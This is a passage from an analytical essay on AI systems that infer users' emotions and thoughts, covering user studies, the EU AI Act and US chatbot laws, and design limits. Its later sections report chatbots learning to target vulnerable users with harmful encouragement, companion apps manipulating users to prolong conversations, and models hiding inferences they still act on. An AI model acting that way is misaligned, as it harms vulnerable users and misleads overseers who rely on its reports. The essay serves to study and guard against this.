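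The thought-detecting robot averaged 4.0, the emotion-detecting robot 3.4, and the robot that detected neither 3.5. A second experiment with 536 people compared only the first two types and found almost the same gap (4.1 against 3.4), about a third of a standard deviation. Grundke and colleagues suggest that people are used to others seeing their emotions and have learned to control what they show, but have no such practice with thoughts.

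The description that people found eerier, however, listed whether people know the answer to a question as one of the thoughts Ellix could detect, and this is among the shallowest inferences a tutor makes. The examples of emotions included whether people feel anxious when answering. The headline, which called Ellix a robot that can read your thoughts, may have caused much of the unease. If so, a tutor that describes itself as listening for hesitation should worry people less than one that claims to read their minds, and the first description would also be more accurate.

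The robot that read neither thoughts nor emotions still monitored people's eyes, faces, voices and posture, and people found it about as eerie as the one that detected emotions. Perhaps the sensors themselves bothered them. But people were reacting to a paragraph of text, and living with such a robot could make someone either more or less uneasy.

Mathur and colleagues asked about more specific uses and told participants to assume that each system worked at least as well as an average person. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average willingness to seek out a hospital chatbot was 0.63 for one that notices when they seem confused and gives directions, and 0.55 for one that monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts staff to severe distress. This difference is consistent with a preference for shallower inferences, but the uses also differed in what was at stake and who received the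 information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

The most popular use, at 0.71, was a device that alerts you when an elderly parent falls. Respondents would receive the alert, but their parents would have to live with the monitoring. In all 12 scenarios, people were more in favor of a system being available to others than of using it themselves, by an average of 0.20. That gap may partly reflect a lack of personal need, but it is still a reason to ask the parent who would live with a robot, as well as the son or daughter who might buy it.

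### Who has the last word on an emotion

A person may accept that a machine infers their feelings and still object when it insists that it is right. *Affective sovereignty* is the principle that people have the final say over what their emotions mean. The term comes from a 2026 proposal by Kim, who defended the principle on ethical grounds and designed ways to build it into emotion-reading systems. Inoshita tries to show why better measurement could never make the principle unnecessary.

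He treats the meaning of an emotional expression as the spread of labels that observers would give it. Let θ꜀ be the share of all possible observers who would choose label c. One of his two measures of their disagreement is:

D = 1 − Σ θ꜀²

D is the chance that two randomly chosen observers would give different labels. If half would say "sad" and half "tired", D is 0.5. More observers would show this split more precisely but would not remove it. Estimates of D from small groups tend to be too low. With five observers, the average estimate would be 0.4 instead of 0.5.

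A machine that confidently labels someone "sad" therefore hides a real ambiguity. Inoshita adds the premise that nobody should treat an instrument's output as settling something the instrument can't determine. For example, a kitchen scale that measures to the nearest gram can't settle a dispute over half a gram. He gives authority over what the machine can't settle to the person who has the emotion, because they know its context best and because wrong labels from outside can distort how they understand themselves.

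The statistical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. For this measure, multiplying the average from five observers by 5/4 removes the understatement, and several hundred observers would show the split quite accurately, so the difficulty of measuring it is mostly practical. A machine that reported "half would say sad, half tired" would capture everything D describes. Disagreement among strangers is also weak evidence of who is right. Observers may disagree about someone who is plainly miserable, or all be fooled by an actor. The woman has special authority because she knows that today is her sister's birthday, and she would still have it if the observers all agreed.

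Suppose a man ends a call with his brother, slams a cupboard and shouts at the robot, "I'm not angry!" If 98 of every 100 observers would call him angry, D is only about 0.04. Inoshita accepts that a machine may have limited authority when so little ambiguity remains. The man therefore has the least protection under Inoshita's argument when a machine is most likely to contradict him.

The man may be wrong about whether he is angry. People often realise an hour later that they were furious, and a friend who says so at the time can be right. But whether he is angry is only part of what his emotion means. He may be frightened for his brother, or ashamed of something he said, and observers who agree that he is angry may not know which. For Inoshita, a person's authority consists in interpreting a feeling in the light of their own history and taking responsibility for that interpretation, not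 in reading their feelings infallibly. The man can therefore have this authority even if he is wrong about whether he is angry.

The principle works better as a rule for how machines should behave than as a theory of who is right about a person's feelings. If a man denies being angry, a robot should not tell him it is 98% sure that he is, record him as angry anyway, or treat him as an angry man next week. It can still respond to what he does. If he throws a plate near a child, the robot should call for help because he threw it, whatever he says about his mood. A car can likewise respond to dangerous driving without deciding whether the driver is in a rage.

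People should also be able to waive this protection. Someone trying to control his temper might ask the robot to tell him when he sounds angry, especially when he denies it. Severe illness is a harder case, because a man in a manic episode may sincerely say that he has never felt better. Others may still offer him help, but his authority over what the feeling means to him is a reason to base the offer on what he has said and done rather than on a label he rejects.

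### Responding without a model of the mind

Jung argues that robots need responsive interaction more than models of hidden minds. If he is right, much of the inference that threatens privacy is unnecessary.

The robot can respond to the grieving woman without deciding that she is grieving. It can leave the second cup alone if she tells it to, stay quiet until she speaks if she doesn't answer its good morning, and remind her if she misses her tablets. It then has nothing about her grief to delete at midnight, leak or sell. A tutor can likewise offer another explanation after a hesitant answer without storing a judgement about the pupil's confidence.

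This approach has limits. The robot still needs a microphone, and someone could later infer grief from a log of unanswered greetings. Some help also depends on seeing a pattern across many exchanges, such as weeks of missed meals. The robot could then describe the pattern ("You've skipped lunch most days this month") and ask whether she would like help, without naming a cause, since she might have been eating at a friend's house.

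Coggins raises the problem that a more responsive robot can also be harder to ignore. Replacing hidden inference with conversation protects her information but may leave her less solitude, because each friendly question calls for an answer. So the robot should know when she wants to be alone, which it can learn from a closed door or a plain instruction. Kismet's curtain worked partly because the robot could not walk round it. A robot that moves about the house would have to stay outside the door until she called it.

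## Limits in law and design

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether their AI systems infer what users keep private. The most detailed law on machines that infer mental states is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and attaches conditions to others. Its rules on these inferences mostly restrict those about feelings. Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots that mainly require companies to watch for users expressing suicidal thoughts and respond when they do.

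### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The Act justifies the ban on the grounds that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful and that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse it.

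The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

The Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Biometric data* means personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It can come from a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a style of typing, but not from the content of a written message. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the same limit into it for consistency.

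Whether tracking emotions is legal depends on the setting as much as on the data. A call centre is not allowed to track its employees' anger through their voices, but it is allowed to track its customers' anger, for example to help employees cope with angry callers. One microphone can easily pick up both voices. The article on emotion recognition in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines deal with this problem only superficially.

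Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the ban on emotion recognition in work and education.

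The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since August 2026, as originally scheduled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message telling players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their face and captures their emotions. People must receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the system. The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is running, although data protection law may require that, and giving notice doesn't make an illegal use legal.

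This duty might not help the woman with the pill bottles. It falls on *deployers*, the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority. The Act excludes anyone who does this for personal, non-professional purposes. A care agency that installed the robot would have to tell her that it infers moods from her voice. If her son bought and installed it, this rule would not require him to tell her. The manufacturer might count as a deployer if it ran the service itself, and it would have separate duties under data protection law.

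Two other bans in Article 5 deal with manipulation. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be unintended, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can cover cases that most philosophical accounts would not count as manipulation, because those accounts require an intention.

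In other ways these bans are narrow. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include grief or a liking for lotteries, unless they form part of a disability or a social situation. A companion app that keeps people talking for another minute and a half by hinting at "one more thing" probably doesn't cause significant harm on any one evening. The Commission notes that the emotion ban doesn't stop companies from using customers' voices to choose which advertisements to show them. Such a system would be illegal only if it met all the conditions of a manipulation ban or broke another law.

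### A school tutor that listens for doubt

If a school required its pupils to use a physics tutor that, like ITSPOKE, analyses their voices for doubt, the setting would clearly fall under the ban. According to the Commission, a language-learning app that recognises emotions is allowed for use outside educational institutions, but not when a school or college requires students to use it.

The tutor's data almost certainly count as biometric data too, because the tutor measures the pitch, loudness and timing of a voice. The AI Act's definition, which the Commission relies on, does not require that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification. EU data protection law does require this, and nobody could identify a pupil from a two-second pause. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under a recital of the Act, the concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light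 of data protection law. On that reading, the tutor's data might not qualify.

It is harder to say whether uncertainty is an emotion. The Act's eleven examples, from happiness to amusement, don't include doubt about a physics answer. Such doubt concerns what a pupil knows, and a pupil can be unsure without feeling much. But the list is open, and the Commission wants it read widely. Its guidelines bar schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, which are no more like anger than doubt is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) also describe a smartwatch that monitors emotions such as "curious" and "bored". If curiosity counts, confusion surely does, and a system that detects hesitation in a pupil's speech may be picking up either confusion or plain doubt.

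The best argument for the tutor relies on a different part of the Act, which doesn't count the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures as emotion recognition. Detecting a smile becomes emotion recognition only when the system concludes that the person is happy. A tutor could therefore follow a rule such as "if the pupil takes more than three seconds, add an explanation" and treat pupils much as a doubt detector would, without labelling anyone as unsure. A court could accept that distinction, and the simpler tutor would also produce no record of doubts for the school to keep.

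The exceptions for therapy and safety don't help an AI physics tutor. The Commission limits the therapeutic exception to certified medical devices and says that measuring students' motivation or satisfaction with their learning doesn't qualify, although assistance for students with autism can. The safety exception is for protecting life and health. At work it can cover monitoring for lapses of concentration around dangerous machines, so a college that teaches people to use such machines might have a case.

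The Commission accepts emotion recognition in role-play exercises for trainee actors or teachers, as long as the results can't affect their evaluation. A tutor would meet the same condition if it used doubt only to trigger explanations and never reported it to whoever gives the marks, so its maker could claim the same treatment. But actors and teachers need to learn how they come across, which is the purpose of those exercises, and the ban has no general exception for learning.

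The tutor also would not be exempt just because its main job is to teach physics. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions as a secondary function, such as exam-monitoring software that also identifies emotions. The Commission's guidelines nearly settle that example, because they allow eye tracking during online exams but not if the system also detects anxiety.

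On the Commission's reading, a tutor that uses pupils' voices to label them as unsure is probably illegal in schools. If a pupil types "gravity?" instead of speaking, the tutor may infer doubt from the question mark, because written content isn't biometric data. Small design changes can reverse the answer again, as the table shows.

| Version of the tutor | Does the emotion ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
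| The school requires it, and it infers doubt from voices | Probably |
| A pupil chooses it at home, and it infers doubt from voices | No, but the high-risk and notice rules probably do |
| The school requires it, and it infers doubt from typed words | No |
| The school requires it, and it infers doubt from typing rhythm | Probably |
| The school requires it, and it transcribes speech and uses only the words | Unclear, especially if the transcript includes pauses |
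| The school requires it, and it asks pupils how sure they are | No |

The typed version still has to follow other rules. The Act separately classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer teaching as high-risk, and data protection law applies to text as well as sound. Hungary's data protection authority has already applied that law to emotion recognition without relying on the definition of biometric data. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, it treated voice recordings as ordinary personal data and ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in them.

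Still, the emotion ban depends on the kind of data a system uses, regardless of how much the system infers about a person. Oddly, this means the ban does not cover a program that infers from a pupil's essays that she is depressed, but probably does cover one that only detects doubt about gravity in her voice.

The better defence of this line is that an inspector can check whether a program records sound much more easily than they can check what it concludes about a child. A weaker defence is that people choose their words but have little control over their voices and faces. This is only partly true, since people often can't foresee what a language model will infer from what they write.

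Schools also lose little from the ban at present, because responding to spoken doubt has so far clearly improved learning only when a hidden person detected the doubt. If a better automatic detector also clearly improved learning, the case for an exception would be stronger, provided that teachers never saw the detector's labels and the tutor didn't keep them.

### American laws on companion chatbots

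California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must publish and follow a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them for help. It also requires a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

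Both laws mostly require companies to respond to distress that users express. Neither requires a chatbot to infer despair from a slow voice or a change in sleeping hours. This avoids many false alarms but leaves gaps. Michael Lines's alleged message that he feared he was "in a crazy delusion" wasn't about suicide or self-harm, so it would not clearly have triggered either law.

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. A high total would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a chatbot that reached many people in danger or from one that showed a helpline number to everyone who mentioned a bad day. The state would learn more if companies also had clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including some without a referral, to estimate false alarms and missed cases.

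Other states intervene at different points. A 2025 Illinois law restricts inference itself by barring licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. A Utah law of the same year restricts what companies do with information, stopping mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, restricts chatbots' behaviour. Companies must prevent them from using manipulation to prolong a child's emotional relationship with them, such as by pretending to be upset when the child wants to leave.

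A company can comply with both the New York and the European rules by looking for suicidal statements in text, which is not emotion recognition under the AI Act. But under the Commission's draft, companions that infer emotions from voice or video calls may count as high-risk. These rules encourage companies to rely on what people say instead of how they sound. That is sensible for detecting suicide risk, because "I've taken an overdose" is far better evidence than a trembling voice.

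### Asking instead of inferring

Designers can adopt stricter limits than the law requires. The simplest is to have the system ask users whether they are unsure instead of inferring it. A pupil who taps "not sure" knows what the AI tutor has learned, and the tutor won't misread slow speech as doubt. Asking therefore reduces errors and unwelcome surprises, but it doesn't stop a company from misusing the answer.

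The usual objections to asking users about their mental states are that questions are tiresome and that people misreport. Zhao and colleagues add that describing oneself takes effort, and that people often struggle to put their needs or motives into words. This objection is serious for deep states such as motives, since someone who takes on too much work may not know why. It is much weaker for shallow states such as confidence, since most people can say whether they feel sure of an answer. Srinivasan and Thomason's users, for example, rated their trust in an AI after every problem.

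A rough calculation shows how much misreporting a tutor could tolerate. Take the ITSPOKE detector whose flags would be right about 35% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unneeded explanation wastes 30 seconds, that missing a real doubt costs the pupil two minutes later on, and that asking takes three seconds. After a flag, the average cost of each policy is:

- always explain: 0.65 × 30 = 19.5 seconds
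- never explain: 0.35 × 120 = 42 seconds
- ask, if pupils answer wrongly with probability e: 3 + e × (19.5 + 42) seconds

Asking loses less time than always explaining as long as e is below about 27%. By the same reasoning, the tutor could drop the detector and ask after every answer. If 20% of answers are unsure, always explaining and never explaining would each lose 24 seconds on average, and asking would lose three seconds plus the time lost to wrong replies.

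The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that every question is equally burdensome. The thirtieth "How sure are you?" of a lesson is more annoying than the first, and pupils may start tapping "sure" just to move on. A tutor could ask only at important steps and leave a button for requesting an explanation at any time. Robots and chatbots that people use all day would have to ask even less often. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking helped most when a system couldn't reliably infer what people wanted, which suggests saving questions for cases where the system's guess is poor and a mistake would matter.

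### Inferring only what the task needs

Designers who do use inference can restrict it to the task, so that an AI tutor estimates a pupil's doubt about a particular answer but not the pupil's temperament. This limit mainly protects against deep inferences and the harm they can do if they leak. The narrow inferences can still be wrong, and a company could collect enough of them to amount to a deep one.

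A limit on which mental states a system infers is easy to apply to a detector built to output only "sure" or "unsure", because nobody can read grief from that output. A language model, however, may form estimates that nobody asked for, such as the estimates of users' moods that Holmov and colleagues extracted. Telling the model to ignore a user's mood may change what it writes without removing the estimate.

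One partial solution is to split the system in two. A small program could process the speech and pass the language model only the words and a single label, such as "unsure". Without the sound, the model could not detect that the pupil had been crying or sounded ill. It could still draw conclusions from the words, and users who wanted it to respond to tone would lose that. But an engineer can verify this limit by checking what data reach the model, whereas it is hard to verify that a model is following an instruction to ignore something.

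### Stating the reading as a question

A system can present its inference to the user as a question, such as "Would it help to go over that again?" This makes people less likely to accept a guess as a measurement. But the system has still made the inference, and polite wording won't make it less objectionable to someone who dislikes being watched.

Timing affects how people react to such a question. Lee and Calvo distinguish readings that a user requests from alerts that the system sends unprompted, which may arrive when the user is busy, with other people or already anxious. Their suggestion that health chatbots should by default report only when asked or in daily or weekly summaries is reasonable but untested.

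In the tutoring experiments, plain explanations succeeded, but the ITSPOKE strategy that named students' doubt aloud failed. This is weak evidence against mentioning an inference about a user's state of mind every time a system makes one. If a response takes little effort and is harmless, the system can offer it without mentioning the inference. There is more reason to check the inference before the system stores it, alerts someone or changes its advice.

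### Showing the user model and allowing corrections

People can object to a wrong or intrusive inference only if they know about it. Showing users the system's model of them reduces secrecy, and letting them correct it helps with some of the errors. Most people who tried TalkTuner's dashboard wanted to see its estimates. Showing the model doesn't prevent manipulation by itself, since a company could show someone an accurate profile and still use it to manipulate them.

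A correction is also worthless unless it changes what the system does. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a model with this in mind. They simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places of six kinds. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and could falsely believe that some places were closed. The model estimated a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then used those estimates and the path so far to predict where the pedestrian was going.

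Because the estimates are separate and readable, someone can edit them and see how the predictions change. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's inferred preference with another, the predicted destination moved towards places of the new kind. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the model became less likely to predict that the pedestrian would go there, though the effect was complicated. In this simple world, making the user model editable did not require giving up much accuracy, since the editable model was competitive with one that had the same training but didn't route its predictions through the estimates.

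Under this design, a pedestrian who corrected the record could still reveal the old preference by the way they walked, because the prediction also depends partly on their current path, which the model receives directly. Similarly, a chatbot user may change a profile entry from "anxious" to "calm", but the messages that led to the entry are still in the conversation, and the model can respond to them. Developers should therefore test whether a correction changes later replies, and tell users when it changes only the stored profile.

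Inferences about real people would be harder to check than inferences about simulated ones. Doering and colleagues point out that records of real behaviour don't label what people believed or wanted, so the records alone can't show whether a model has inferred someone's beliefs or only found a pattern that correlates with them. Users' corrections could supply some of the missing labels. But users can be mistaken too, so a tutor can reasonably keep its own estimate of a pupil's knowledge alongside the pupil's estimate, as Mr. Collins did. A system has much less reason to keep an emotion label that the person has rejected.

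### Forgetting after the session

A system with no memory between sessions can't compile a user's hesitation over ninety mornings into a record of decline, and it has less data to leak, sell or hand over to a relative. This only works if the system deletes the conversations as well as the conclusions it drew about the user.

Erasing a system's memory between sessions gives users little protection within a session, since a companion app can delay a user's goodbye after only a few messages. It may not prevent emotional dependence either, because memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

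Forgetting can also harm people who need continuity. If a man mentions suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question about medicines on Thursday, a system that kept nothing from Monday may miss the danger. A sensible default is to delete inferences at the end of each session and let users choose what to keep. There should be a narrow exception for serious danger, which the company explains in advance and which expires.

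### Keeping the inference away from sales and engagement

A company could promise never to use inferences about users' mental states to sell them something or keep them talking. This is the most direct protection against manipulation, and it applies regardless of an inference's depth or accuracy. It doesn't address the privacy objection, because the system still makes the inferences. Users' discomfort with advertisers' use of inferences suggests that they also care about how inferences are used, not only whether they are made.

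A company can break the promise without anyone deciding to. Suppose it trains a chatbot partly on how long conversations last. If sad questions keep lonely people online, training will favour asking such questions, even though no engineer wrote a rule about lonely users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned in this way to single out users who would reward harmful encouragement. A useful promise must therefore cover the signals used in training and the experiments used to choose which version to release, as well as the code that chooses advertisements. Utah's advertising rule doesn't cover those training signals or experiments.

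Some engagement is good for the user. For example, an AI tutor might increase a pupil's time on the program by noticing that she is about to give up and persuading her to try one more problem. Whether such a design serves her depends on whether the company measures success by what she learns or by how long she stays. The wellness app Flourish did not use manipulative messages when users said goodbye, which suggests that avoiding them is commercially possible, although Flourish is a public benefit corporation and may face less pressure than its rivals.

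### Testing how vulnerable users fare

The last limit is a check on all the others. Testers write pairs of conversations that are identical except for a sign of vulnerability, such as a recent bereavement or a habit of doing what one is told, and compare the replies:

difference = P(harmful reply | sign present) − P(harmful reply | sign absent)

In one version of Williams and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding difference between gameable users and the others was 55 percentage points.

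An ordinary audit can miss harm to a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 75% of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and to nobody else. Then 1.5% of all conversations would be harmful, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 22% of the time (0.985¹⁰⁰). If testers instead wrote 100 conversations as members of that group, they would expect about 75 harmful replies.

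The method finds only the signs that testers think of. In one of Williams and colleagues' versions, the sign was a liking for red, which testers would be unlikely to list as a vulnerability. Testers can reduce this problem by also searching real conversations for groups of users who get unusually harmful replies, though that means analysing users even more closely. Testers also have to judge whether a difference is harmful, because some differences are justified, such as speaking more gently to bereaved users.

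Paired tests are particularly useful with language models because they don't depend on the model's reports of what it has inferred. A developer can train a chatbot never to mention a user's mood and to say, if asked, that it hasn't formed a view. That hides the inference without removing it, and the chatbot could still recommend a loan more warmly to someone who sounds desperate. If its recommendations are the same for desperate and calm versions of the same customer, the company has good evidence that the hidden estimate isn't affecting them. But the estimate may still be there, and anyone with access to the model's internal activity might be able to read it.
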